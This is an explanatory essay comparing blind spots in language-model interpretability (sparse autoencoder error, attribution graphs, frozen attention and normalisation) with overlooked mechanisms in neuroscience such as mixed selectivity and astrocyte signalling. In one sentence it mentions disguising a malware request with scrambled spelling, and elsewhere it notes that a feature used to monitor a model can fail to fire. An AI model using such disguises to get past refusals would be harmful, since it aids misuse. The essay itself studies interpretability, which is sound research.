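# What Neuroscience's Overlooked Mechanisms Suggest About Blind Spots in Model Interpretability

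## What interpretability examines, and what it would mean to miss something

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network produces its outputs. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as translating a network's computations into algorithms that a person can follow. Today the field mainly studies large language models, which take in text and predict what comes next using up to hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Engineers design the training procedure, but training sets the parameters, so nobody specifies in advance how the model will add two numbers or decide to refuse a request. Researchers have to work that out afterwards.

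Neuroscientists have had the same problem with brains for much longer. Both groups study systems with too many parts to follow one by one, so they describe some parts, trace some connections and set the rest aside. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, argue that interpretability researchers can borrow tools and warnings from neuroscience. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, find similar gaps between evidence and conclusion in the two fields. Some of the warnings concern processing that neuroscientists had set aside and later found to matter. To judge whether these warnings apply to language models, we need some detail about what a model does and how much of that researchers describe.

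### A forward pass through a transformer

Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on a type of network called the transformer. A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, typically a list of some thousands of numbers. From then on there is one running vector at each token position, the residual stream, and each layer of the network changes it by adding something to it. One run from input text to a prediction of the next token is a forward pass. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, slightly simplified, a layer takes the residual stream h and performs two additions:

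h′ = h + Attention(h)

h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

At any depth, the residual stream equals the original token vectors plus everything that earlier layers wrote. This lets interpretability researchers ask how much each component contributed to the total. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into one score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities.

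Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. An attention head multiplies the residual stream at each position by three learned matrices to get a query q, a key k and a value v. To decide how strongly position t should read from position s, which is either an earlier position or t itself, the head compares the query at t with the key at s:

score(t, s) = q(t) · k(s) / √d

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products, and d is the length of the two vectors. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1:

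weight(t, s) = exp(score(t, s)) / (sum of exp(score(t, s′)) over all readable positions s′)

For instance, three positions with scores of 2, 1 and 0 receive weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. These weights form the attention pattern. The head sums the values using these weights, and a final matrix maps the result back into the residual stream. Researchers treat a head as two parts: the QK (query-key) circuit, which determines where it reads, and the OV (output-value) circuit, which determines what it copies from there. A layer runs many heads in parallel and adds their outputs. When a model generates text one token at a time, it stores the keys and values of earlier positions in a key-value cache, which later positions read.

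The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each position separately. Each of its hidden units, an MLP neuron, takes a weighted sum of the entries in the residual stream, adds a constant and passes the result through a fixed curve. The simplest curve, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone. The neuron then writes its own fixed vector back into the residual stream, scaled by the result. (Many recent models use a gated version, which multiplies two such sums together.)

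Diagrams also tend to leave out normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before an attention or MLP block reads it. The scaling factor depends on the whole vector, so if one component writes something very large, the next block reads everything else at reduced strength. Barez and colleagues omit normalisation from their equations, as most authors do, because for a fixed input the factor is just a number that one can fold into the neighbouring terms, but that number changes with the input.

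### From neurons to features

Many MLP neurons in language models are polysemantic, meaning they respond strongly to several apparently unrelated concepts. This makes them hard to explain individually, even though the neuron looks like the natural thing to explain. The approach worked better in image networks, where early work found neurons that responded to curves and other recognisable shapes.

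The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition. A space with d dimensions can hold only d mutually perpendicular directions, but a great many more that are nearly perpendicular. If only a few concepts are present at any moment, a model can give each its own direction, let the directions overlap slightly, and store more concepts than it has neurons. Each neuron then helps represent many concepts. Barez and colleagues call this a hypothesis, citing 2024 work by Lecomte and colleagues in which polysemantic neurons appeared even when there were enough neurons for each concept to have its own. By 2026, some researchers had returned to treating neurons as a workable unit of analysis.

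Most of the field, though, now works with features, which are directions in activation space (the space of the vectors inside the model) that researchers take to stand for single concepts. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that features are hypotheses about the variables a model uses, whereas the architecture fixes what the neurons and heads are. Hu and colleagues treat every unit of explanation as a hypothesis, including neurons. Readable results at one level do not by themselves show that the computation is organised at that level.

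The standard tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Suppose an activation has only three entries, (3.3, 5.0, 2.0), and the dictionary contains the directions A = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and B = (0, 0.6, 0.8). The SAE might assign A a strength of 5 and B a strength of 2. Then:

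5 × A + 2 × B = (3, 4, 0) + (0, 1.2, 1.6) = (3.0, 5.2, 1.6)

The original activation differs from this by (0.3, −0.2, 0.4), which is the reconstruction error. Training penalises both the squared error and the total strength of the active features, so some error nearly always remains.

In this example the error makes up less than one per cent of the activation's squared length, but it could still change what the next layer computes. A ReLU neuron there with weights (4, −3, 2) would have a weighted sum of −0.4 on the reconstruction, so it would output zero. On the true activation the sum would be 2.2, and the neuron would fire. The size of an error is a poor guide to its effect, which depends on what later components read.

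The features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns also depend partly on its random starting point. Barez and colleagues report that SAEs trained on the same data from different starting points often share fewer than half of their features, although broader clusters of meaning may be more consistent.

### From features to attribution graphs

An SAE describes what is present at one place in the model, but not how the model computed it. A transcoder models the computation in an MLP layer by learning to predict the layer's output from its input, using a few active features in place of thousands of neurons.

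In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic built the most influential version of this. Each feature in their cross-layer transcoder reads from the residual stream at one layer and writes to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. Substituting the transcoder for all the MLPs gives a replacement model. To study one prompt, the researchers also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation factors at the values recorded when the original model processed the prompt, and they add back whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce at each layer. The resulting model matches the original's activations and output exactly on that prompt, but this is limited evidence of the transcoder's accuracy because the added terms are precisely what it got wrong.

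With everything else frozen, the effect of one feature on another is the source feature's strength times a fixed weight, and the input to any feature is the sum of the effects arriving at it. An attribution graph is a diagram of these effects, whose nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the errors and the possible outputs. In one worked example, the model completes an acronym for a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group" after the prompt has supplied the N. Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each feed features that promote the right letter in the right place, those feed a feature for saying "DAG", and the model outputs "DAG". Full graphs are far too large to read, since even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The researchers therefore prune them, typically to a tenth of the nodes, which reduces the behaviour explained by about a fifth.

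In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) object that explaining an attribution graph is different from explaining the model's computation. The graph cannot produce the output by itself, because it needs the original model to supply the attention patterns, normalisation factors and errors. They decompose the model's parameters instead.

### The neuron doctrine, the point neuron and the wiring diagram

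Neuroscience settled on its own basic unit in the late nineteenth century. In 1873 Camillo Golgi invented a stain that made whole nerve cells visible, including their branching dendrites and long axons. Golgi believed that the axons merged into one continuous net. Santiago Ramón y Cajal used the same stain and argued from 1888 that nerve cells are separate, and that each is a fundamental unit of both anatomy and function. According to the historical review *Cajal’s contributions to vestibular research*, he added in 1889 that signals pass from the dendrites and cell body to the axon, and from there to the dendrites of the next cell. Wilhelm Waldeyer coined the word "neuron", and the position became known as the neuron doctrine.

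The mathematical simplification that followed, the point neuron, ignores the cell's shape, adds up its weighted inputs and applies one threshold or curve to the total. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts showed that networks of such units can perform logic. For example, a unit that fires when the sum of two inputs, each 0 or 1, exceeds a threshold computes AND if the threshold is 1.5 and OR if it is 0.5. Artificial neural networks grew out of this model, as *A dendrite is a dendrite is a dendrite?* recounts, and the ungated MLP neuron is still a point neuron with a smoother response. Specialists in single cells were never satisfied with the point neuron as an account of biology. *Cellular computation and cognition* criticizes standard models for having "consistently ignored" computation inside the cell ever since McCulloch and Pitts, although biophysicists have studied it for decades.

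If neurons are the units, the natural next step is to map their connections. A wiring diagram, or connectome, records every synapse between neurons in a nervous system. The first, from the 1980s, was of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* presents one for the fruit fly, with roughly 100,000 neurons and 100 million synapses.

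Researchers have long disputed how much such maps explain. *Connectomes* argues in their favour that nobody could reverse-engineer a microprocessor without its circuit diagram. The counterargument is that the worm's complete map did not by itself explain how its nervous system produces its behaviour. Both positions can be right, since a map can be necessary and still not be enough. The maps fall short partly because most of them come from electron microscopy, which does not reveal every kind of signalling. *Disentangling how the brain is wired* lists kinds that it misses, among them direct electrical connections between cells and chemicals that diffuse through the surrounding tissue.

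Interpretability resembles this work, and Ameisen and colleagues use the word "connectome" for the prompt-independent weights between their transcoder features. But a point neuron is a simplified description of a living cell, and biologists may always discover something about the cell that the description omits. An MLP neuron is completely defined by its formula, and anyone with access to a model's parameters can read every number in a forward pass. A transformer therefore cannot contain anything like an undiscovered signalling chemical, and interpretability researchers can miss something only because of what they chose to describe.

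### Missing computation

It therefore makes sense to define missing computation relative to an explanation, as processing that affects the output but does not appear in the units and links the explanation uses. The same operation can be missing from one explanation of a model and present in another. Computation can go missing in at least four ways, which call for different remedies.

Attribution graphs leave some computation unexplained, as error nodes. These nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so a researcher can see that something influenced the output but cannot trace where it came from. Ameisen and colleagues encountered this problem when they asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model that Anthropic released in 2024, to write malware, using scrambled spelling to disguise the request. The model refused, but almost all the graph's nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the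 researchers could not trace the refusal back to those words.

The analysis also leaves out computation that it holds fixed. Freezing an attention pattern preserves the information that a head copied but hides why the head read from that position. In the acronym example, the word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph. The researchers suspect that it mainly affects the attention patterns, which the graph takes as given. Normalisation is frozen too, so if a researcher changes one feature, the frozen version does not recompute its scaling factors as the original model would, and the two may respond differently.

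An explanation can also include all the right parts but wrongly treat their effects as additive. When both inputs to the AND unit above are 1, removing either one switches the unit off, so each appears to account for the entire output, and the two contributions sum to twice the actual output. When both inputs to the OR unit are 1, removing either one changes nothing, so both contributions appear to be zero. No list of separate contributions describes either unit correctly. Transcoders rely on the assumption that a sparse sum of features approximates an MLP well, and Barez and colleagues warn that this may fail where features interact in complicated ways.

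Finally, the computation may lie outside what researchers chose to study. Most circuit methods explain the choice of one token, while a lie or a plan can extend over hundreds. Attribution graphs by default show only active features, but a feature's inactivity can also matter. Ameisen and colleagues found "can't answer" features that known names suppress, and a graph of active features will not show why these were inactive. Language models also increasingly run inside scaffolding, the code, tools, files and other models that turn single forward passes into an agent. An explanation of one forward pass does not cover what the agent wrote to a file an hour earlier.

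### Three ways to test for it

The most direct test is to replace the model, or part of it, with its explanation and measure how much worse the predictions become. Researchers usually report this as loss recovery, where the loss measures how badly the model predicts text and ablation means removing or replacing a component to see what changes:

loss recovery = (loss with reconstruction − loss with ablation) / (original loss − loss with ablation)

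If the original loss is 2.0, the loss with the layer ablated is 6.0 and the loss with the reconstruction is 2.4, then recovery is 90 per cent. The figure depends heavily on the baseline. If a gentler ablation had raised the loss only to 3.0, the same reconstruction would score 60 per cent, so the raw losses are worth asking for too.

Small errors also accumulate when several layers run on reconstructions. The largest cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained on an 18-layer model had an average reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent, yet the full replacement model agreed with the original on the most likely next token only half the time. That is a lot of disagreement, even though the test was harder than ordinary text because it left out prompts on which the model was very confident. The test also covers only what the researchers replaced. They left the attention layers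 running as normal, so even a perfect score would not have shown whether they understood attention.

A second approach is to ablate everything the explanation leaves out and check that the behaviour survives, as it should if the explanation is complete. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit, the set of components and links that researchers hold responsible for a behaviour, typically accounts for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in that behaviour. But removing all the omitted components at once can make an explanation look more complete than it is. If two of them push the output by +3 and −3, removing both changes nothing, even though removing either one alone would change the output a lot. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore require that the unneeded parts be removable in any combination, including those chosen to do the most damage. They have applied this standard to a four-layer model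 with 67 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

Ablation can understate or exaggerate what a component does. When researchers ablate attention heads, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input, so a small effect does not prove that a head contributed nothing. Hu and colleagues use songbirds to warn of the opposite error. Briefly silencing one brain region in zebra finches disrupts their song at once, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recover. The sudden silencing also disturbed downstream circuits, which made the region's own contribution look larger than it is.

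The most demanding test of an explanation is whether it lets someone predict what the model will do on inputs that weren't used to build the explanation. If it captures the computation, that person should predict more accurately than someone who has seen only the model's behaviour. Barez and colleagues propose measuring this difference in accuracy. They also cite a discouraging 2026 result from Karvonen and colleagues, who found that AI agents given tools for reading activations were no better at predicting what a model would do in altered situations than agents given only transcripts.

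Researchers can also predict the effects of interventions. When Ameisen and colleagues changed features in both the original model and its frozen replacement, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 is identical), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. They suspect that the replacement got the sizes of the effects wrong largely because it does not recompute normalisation. If they are right, testing predictions revealed an omission that did not show on the original prompt, where the replacement matched the model exactly.

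### The question from neuroscience

The standard account in interpretability describes a model as features joined by additive links, traced through one forward pass with attention patterns and normalisation held at their recorded values. The standard account in neuroscience described the brain as point neurons joined by synapses. It was good enough to explain some functions, but it left out processing that others turned out to depend on. Do language models also rely on processing that interpretability's standard account leaves out? If so, can the history of neuroscience help us find it?

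## Signals dismissed as noise, and the error that sparse autoencoders leave

Neuroscientists usually explain a recording using variables from the experiment, such as what the animal saw, what it chose, and whether it got a reward. They have tended to treat activity these variables do not explain as noise, and to overlook neurons they cannot label. In two well-known cases, the neglected activity had a good deal of structure. The nearest counterpart to such activity in interpretability is the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and transcoders.

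### Prefrontal neurons without clean tuning

The prefrontal cortex helps animals keep information in mind and act on it according to rules. Many of its neurons respond in ways that are hard to describe. A neuron might respond to one object, but only when it comes second in a sequence, and only in one version of the task. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity. They saw it often but seldom analysed it, preferring neurons whose responses they could easily describe.

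In 2013 a group of theorists and experimenters used recordings from monkeys doing a memory task to work out what the mixed neurons contribute. Each monkey saw two objects in sequence and had to remember both the objects and their order. After a delay, it either judged whether a new sequence matched the old one or picked out the two objects in the right order from a larger set. Twelve possible sequences and two kinds of test made 24 conditions.

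The group asked how many ways a simple readout, a point neuron that took the recorded activity as its input, could divide these conditions into two sets. The number of divisions it can make grows exponentially with the number of dimensions the activity occupies, so counting them gives an estimate of dimensionality.

A smaller case shows why mixing helps. Suppose one neuron signals a and another signals b, each with a value of 0 or 1. There are four conditions and 16 ways to split them into two groups, including the two that put every condition on one side. A readout of these two neurons can make 14 of the splits. It cannot separate the conditions where exactly one of a and b is present from the other two, in either direction (the "exclusive or", XOR, and its reverse). Adding a neuron that fires only when both are present makes all 16 splits possible, because a + b − 2ab equals 1 only when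 exactly one is present. A neuron that just added a and b would not help.

Activity in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex was high-dimensional because of the mixed neurons. A decoder could read each aspect of the task from the population even after the researchers had removed individual neurons' selectivity for that aspect. When the monkeys made mistakes, the dimensionality collapsed, although a decoder could still identify the objects they had seen. The memory of the objects was apparently intact, but the mixture of signals that would have let other neurons use it flexibly had weakened.

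Later work on mice fits this picture. *A distributed and efficient population code of mixed selectivity neurons* describes a task in which mice had to combine an earlier cue with a later one to know which way to turn. In the retrosplenial cortex, towards the back of the brain, each cell carried 86 per cent less information about the combination on error trials than on correct trials with the same cues. The mice completed both kinds of trial with similar timing, so the errors were probably not just lapses of attention. These findings are correlations and do not prove that the mixed signals caused the correct choices.

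A polysemantic MLP neuron looks much like a mixed-selectivity neuron, and most interpretability researchers responded by looking for cleaner units. The prefrontal result is only a limited warning against this, because a signal for "both a and b" is one more direction in activation space, and an SAE or transcoder can learn a feature for it. Ameisen and colleagues found such features when they studied addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5. If the dictionary has no feature for a combination, though, some of that signal will probably end up in the reconstruction error.

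### Movements in the noise

A neuron rarely responds the same way twice, even to the same stimulus. Experimenters often average over many trials to remove this variation, which works if the variation is unrelated to the task.

Musall, Kaufman and colleagues (2019), in *Single-trial neural dynamics are dominated by richly varied movements*, checked what the variation consisted of. They trained 11 mice to lick a left or right spout to show which side clicks or flashes came from. During the task, they filmed the mice's faces and bodies and imaged activity across the upper surface of the cortex. They then fitted a linear model that predicted this activity from task variables (such as the stimulus and the choice), movements the task required (such as licking), and movements it did not require (such as whisking and shifts of a hind leg).

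The full model predicted 41.2 per cent of the variance. Each group's share depends on how one counts, because the groups overlap:

| Group of variables | Variance predicted by this group alone | Variance lost when this group is scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| Task variables | 17.6% | 2.9% |
| Instructed movements | 17.3% | 3.6% |
| Uninstructed movements | 38.3% | 17.8% |

By either count, uninstructed movements predicted far more than the task did. *Movement and Performance Explain Widespread Cortical Activity in a Visual Detection Task* (2020) reports a separate mouse experiment in which a linear model explained 33 to 55 per cent of the variance, and movements were again among the largest factors.

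The task variables alone reproduced the trial-averaged activity almost perfectly but left about 83 per cent of the single-trial variance unexplained. Testing the task-based account only against averages would therefore have made it look nearly complete. The averages also still included the effects of movement, because some movements happened at the same point in every trial. Musall and colleagues found neurons with similar averages whose activity reflected quite different combinations of movement and cognition.

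Also in 2019, experimenters recorded more than 10,000 neurons at a time in the visual cortex of mice and separated structure from true noise. They divided the neurons into two sets and looked for patterns of activity that both sets shared, since noise private to each neuron would not appear in both. With no stimulus, and mostly in darkness, about 67 per cent of the variance in the 128 leading patterns was reliable in this sense. Movements of the mouse's face predicted 21 per cent of the variance, roughly a third of the reliable part. When the mice saw pictures, the signals for pictures and for behaviour overlapped in only one dimension, so the movement signals did little to obscure the visual ones.

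Movement does not fully explain every signal that looks cognitive. *Anterior cingulate cortex mixes retrospective cognitive signals and ongoing movement signatures* presents a similar analysis of a frontal region in mice, where posture and movement could not fully account for signals about previous trials.

Unlike a mouse's brain, a language model produces the same activations whenever it is given the same text, apart from tiny rounding differences. The input therefore determines the reconstruction error, so nobody needs to test whether that error is a reliable signal. We still have to find out whether it reflects processing that the model uses or only the limitations of the SAE.

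### Splitting the leftover

Larger dictionaries leave less error, but with diminishing returns. In 2024 Gao and colleagues found that the error follows a power law plus a constant:

error(n) ≈ c + a · n^(−b)

Here n is the number of features in the dictionary, and a, b and c are fitted numbers. As n grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and c remains. Gao and colleagues suspected that c came from components of the activations denser than ordinary SAE features, perhaps resembling random noise.

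Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error itself. They collected about 247,000 activations from each of several open models made by Google and Meta. For each SAE, they looked for a single matrix B that would predict the error from the original activation x, fitting it on 150,000 activations and testing it on the rest. This splits every activation into three parts:

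x = SAE(x) + Bx + r

Bx is the linear error, and the remainder r is the nonlinear error.

Suppose an SAE has no feature for the third entry of a three-entry activation. Its error is then always (0, 0, x₃), which multiplying the activation by a matrix can reproduce exactly. An SAE that lacks some features will tend to leave error of this kind. Now suppose the SAE has the right feature but switches it off whenever its strength is below 1. A strength of 0.8 leaves an error of 0.8, and a strength of 1.2 leaves none. No matrix can reproduce an error that vanishes as the signal grows. The SAE's own threshold can therefore produce nonlinear error even if the model did nothing nonlinear.

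The linear part was surprisingly large, with B predicting between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. The size of the error was even easier to predict from the activation, with 70 to 95 per cent of its variance explained. The tokens that a small SAE reconstructed badly were mostly ones that a large SAE also reconstructed badly.

With the number of active features held fixed, the linear error shrank as dictionaries grew. The nonlinear error stayed roughly constant in the middle layers, even though dictionary sizes varied by orders of magnitude, and fell somewhat in other layers. If the middle-layer trend continues, no larger dictionary will bring the total error in those layers below the nonlinear part. This is an extrapolation, but it gives a reason to doubt that scaling alone will remove the error.

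Another option is to allow more features to be active at once, which reduced the nonlinear part of the error in Engels and colleagues' data. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs that aimed for 80 active features per token with SAEs that aimed for 160, using small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The larger number had little effect on how much variance the SAEs explained, but when the model ran on the reconstructions, its predictions were closer to the original. Signals that make up very little of the variance evidently mattered to the output. Variance can also mislead in the other direction, because a few extremely large entries, called massive activations, can dominate it. He, Wang and colleagues also found that reconstructing the output of attention layers generally harmed predictions more than reconstructing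 the residual stream or the output of MLPs.

### Features that fire on much of the text

SAEs rest on the assumption that any one concept is absent most of the time. This is reasonable for a concept like the Golden Gate Bridge, but some things are relevant at every token, such as how far into the text the model is or how uncertain it is about the next word. SAEs also learn some features that are active on a large share of tokens. Many researchers suspected that these "dense features" were artefacts of training.

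In 2025, Sun and colleagues tested whether the training procedure produces dense features regardless of the data. They took the activations, removed the directions that the dense features covered, and trained new SAEs on what was left. The new SAEs learned few dense features, which suggests that the original ones describe something in the model.

Many of the dense features also formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. An SAE feature can only be zero or positive, so describing a quantity that varies both ways takes two of them. Sun and colleagues linked various dense features to position in the text, the current context, parts of speech, the first letter of the next word, and how evenly the model spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens.

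Dense features are probably the closest thing in a language model to the movement signals in mouse cortex. Both are always present alongside other activity, and researchers were inclined to discount both. However, the SAE had already found the dense features, so the risk was that someone would filter them out or ignore them when reading the results. A dense signal that the SAE fails to represent is a harder problem. Engels and colleagues suggest adding a small, always-on channel to SAEs, alongside the sparse features, to represent such signals.

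### How much attribution graphs leave unexplained

Errors matter more when researchers connect features into a graph, because each step in the explanation depends on the ones before it. Ameisen and colleagues trained a cross-layer transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku with 30 million features, three times as many as for their 18-layer model. It used an average of 235 active features per token, and its reconstruction error was still 21.7 per cent, nearly twice the error for the 18-layer model.

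They measured the effect on their graphs with two scores. The completeness score is the share of the input to the graph's nodes, weighted by each node's importance, that comes from features or prompt tokens rather than error nodes. The replacement score is stricter because it counts only influence on the output that can be traced all the way back to the prompt. If every node gets 80 per cent of its input from features or tokens, 64 per cent of the influence can be traced back over two steps (0.8 × 0.8) and 41 per cent over four.

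For one prompt that Ameisen and colleagues offer as representative, completeness was 0.80 and replacement was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder. With a separate transcoder for each layer, completeness was nearly the same, at 0.78, but replacement dropped to 0.37. The cross-layer version does better largely because its paths are shorter. On a prompt about capital cities, its average path was 2.3 steps long, compared with 3.7 for the separate transcoders.

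Those shorter paths may leave out a real mechanism. In the graph from the separate transcoders, features for Copenhagen activated a feature for Denmark, and the two groups then reinforced each other over several layers. The cross-layer graph does not show this. If the original model does work that way, the cross-layer graph has omitted part of its computation, and no error node marks the omission.

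Pruning the graphs to a readable size loses more. On another acronym prompt, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, while the default setting left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70. The labels can also be wrong, and these scores don't measure that. Labels are unusually easy to check in arithmetic, because one can test a feature on every possible sum, but the researchers still mislabelled some features at first. They thought the feature for "6 plus 9" represented any sum ending in 5.

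The graphs do contain real information about the model. Ameisen and colleagues ablated features and compared the effects on other features with the influence the graph assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 would mean a perfect match in order. But larger dictionaries, which reconstruct activations better, were slightly worse at predicting the direction of intervention effects over many layers and clearly worse at predicting their size.

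In their companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the Anthropic researchers estimated that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Error nodes are only part of the reason the share isn't higher, since the graphs also don't explain how attention patterns form. The estimate is the researchers' judgement of their own method, and it dates from March 2025, so it may not hold for newer methods or much more capable models.

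### Lost computation or a poor fit

We can't tell from any of these figures what the error consists of. It might contain computation that the SAE missed, or it might arise because the SAE represents something simple badly. Several experiments help distinguish between these possibilities.

The easiest approach is to keep the SAE's choice of features and refit only their strengths. SAEs trained with a penalty on total feature strength underestimate every strength. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tested refitting on a toy model whose true features were known. For an SAE trained with the penalty, refitting raised the strengths by 22.5 per cent and closed 91.2 per cent of the reconstruction gap, so nearly all of that SAE's error came from poorly fitted strengths. An SAE without the penalty, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest features, showed almost no underestimation.

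The SAEs that Engels and colleagues studied are less prone to shrinkage, although some of their reconstructions were still about 10 per cent too short. If the linear error had only made up for the lost length, it would have pointed in the same direction as the activation, with a cosine similarity near 1. The similarity was around 0.5, so shrinkage explains only part of the linear error.

One can also use a better search procedure to choose features from the same dictionary. Engels and colleagues did this with an algorithm that builds up the reconstruction of each activation step by step. Total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5 per cent, but the nonlinear error hardly changed. This is evidence against the idea that the nonlinear error comes mainly from SAEs picking the wrong features, though the dictionary itself may still be at fault.

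If the error contains features that the first SAE missed, a second SAE trained on the error should find them. Engels and colleagues trained one SAE on the linear error and another on the nonlinear error, in a case where the two errors were about equal in size. The SAE trained on the linear error explained about 46 per cent of the variance in its data, and the one trained on the nonlinear error explained about 41 per cent. The features from the nonlinear error were also about 5 percentage points less interpretable, as measured by how well a language model could predict when a feature would fire from a description of it. Engels and colleagues concluded that the nonlinear error contains fewer missed features. The differences are in the expected direction, but they are small, and both SAEs found some features.

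To test whether the error matters to the model, Engels and colleagues ran the model on the SAE's reconstruction plus one part of the error at a time. Each part improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size. Later layers therefore do not ignore the nonlinear error. This does not show that the nonlinear error contains a distinct computation, because restoring it would also improve predictions if the SAE had merely distorted a signal that later layers needed.

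In 2024 Gurnee found that SAE errors damaged a model's predictions more than random changes of the same size, which suggested that the errors contained something especially important. Follow-up work replaced the random changes with differences between pairs of real activations, and the gap disappeared. Changes in random directions affect a model's predictions unusually little, so the original baseline had made the SAE errors look worse than they were.

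The most informative experiment would trace the error to its source. Engels and colleagues made a start by trying to predict the error in one layer's residual stream from SAE reconstructions of the components that feed into it. Each reconstruction predicted between 4 and 14 per cent of the nonlinear error, so most of it still has no known source. I would change my reading if someone identified a specific computation in the remainder and showed that removing it changes a specific behaviour.

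The prefrontal studies suggest a way to test whether a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction error contains computation that the model uses. Their strongest evidence came from comparing an animal's successful and failed trials with the same cues. Researchers could likewise take nearly identical prompts, only some of which the model answers correctly, and check whether the reconstruction error differs consistently between the correct and incorrect runs. They could then transfer the error from a correct run into an incorrect one. If the answer improved, and an error of the same size from an unrelated prompt had no such effect, that would be good evidence that the autoencoder had missed part of the computation.

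An SAE with low reconstruction error may still fail to detect some concepts. In Bal's toy model, some SAE features pointed in almost exactly the right direction but never fired when the concept was present. This happened with 2 of the 22 matched features in a well-trained SAE and 17 of 22 in a poor one. Bal then checked a published SAE for GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, against 83 concepts. Only 7 had a closely matching feature, and ablating 1 of those 7 features had no effect. Seven is too few to estimate a rate, but a researcher who relied on that feature to monitor the model would have missed the concept.

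## What decides which connections count: astrocytes and attention patterns

A wiring diagram shows which neurons can influence which others, but the strength of that influence also depends on the chemicals around each synapse. In a transformer, the OV circuit determines what an attention head would copy from each position, and the attention pattern determines how much of it the head copies. Both neuroscientists and interpretability researchers had good descriptions of some connections before they could explain what controlled them.

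### The receptor on the other cell

Norepinephrine, also called noradrenaline, is a chemical the brain uses to adjust its activity when something important or unexpected happens. Among other things, it weakens certain synapses in the hippocampus, a region involved in memory. For about 80 years, most neuroscientists assumed it worked by binding to receptors on neurons.

Astrocytes have receptors for it too. Unlike neurons, these star-shaped cells do not fire electrical impulses, but the calcium inside them rises when they detect certain chemicals. The fine branches of a single astrocyte reach around 100,000 synapses. Neuroscientists long regarded astrocytes as support cells that kept neurons supplied and cleaned up after them.

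Lefton, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Norepinephrine Signals Through Astrocytes To Modulate Synapses*, tested the usual assumption in slices of mouse hippocampus. They stimulated one group of neurons and measured the response in the next group, and the response fell when they added norepinephrine. At individual synapses, transmission failed more often, but the successful signals were as large as before, so the sending neuron was releasing its transmitter less reliably. A drug that blocks the α1A norepinephrine receptor prevented the change.

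All of this fitted the idea that norepinephrine binds to α1A receptors on the sending neuron, but two details did not. Activating these receptors normally raises calcium in a cell, which should make a neuron release more transmitter. The effect on synapses also required about 12 times as much norepinephrine as the receptor needs for binding.

The researchers then used viruses to delete the receptor's gene from neurons in some mice and from astrocytes in others. Norepinephrine still weakened the synapses as much as in control mice after the deletion from neurons, but it had no effect after the deletion from astrocytes. The viruses did not reach every cell, so a few remaining receptors on neurons could have produced the weakening in the first group. The result in the second group makes that unlikely, because norepinephrine had no effect there even though the neurons kept all their receptors.

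Earlier experiments in the same study were less clear. The researchers suppressed the astrocytes' calcium responses in three ways, and each time some of norepinephrine's effect on synapses seemed to remain. One method reduced the calcium response by 75 per cent, and norepinephrine kept about 21 per cent of its usual effect. Lefton and colleagues thought the remainder came from incomplete suppression, but they acknowledged that neurons might directly account for 20 to 30 per cent of the effect. The deletion results favour incomplete suppression, since a neuronal contribution of that size should have survived the loss of the astrocytes' receptors. In the version that *Science* published, Lefton, Wu and colleagues (2025) call the effect "completely independent" of norepinephrine's binding to neurons.

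### From norepinephrine to adenosine

When norepinephrine raises calcium in astrocytes, they release ATP, a molecule best known for carrying energy inside cells. Enzymes outside the cell break the ATP down into adenosine. The adenosine binds to A1 receptors on the sending neuron, which then releases less transmitter at the synapse.

Lefton and colleagues interrupted this chain at several points. Norepinephrine no longer weakened synapses when they blocked A1 receptors or added an enzyme that destroys adenosine. It also had no effect in mice that lack CD73, the enzyme that carries out the last step in making adenosine from ATP. Adenosine applied directly to slices from these mice still weakened the synapses, so the synapses could respond to adenosine but weren't receiving it.

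Earlier researchers had mostly used drugs, which block a receptor on every cell that has it. Their experiments correctly showed that the receptor mattered and that the change occurred in the sending neuron. It was natural to conclude that the receptor was on that neuron too, especially since most people thought other cells were inactive and few could alter one cell type at a time. The pathway was already partly known, however. Pankratov and Lalo (2015), in *Role for astroglial α1-adrenoreceptors in gliotransmission and control of synaptic plasticity*, had shown that α1 receptors could make astrocytes in the neocortex release ATP, which acted on nearby neurons.

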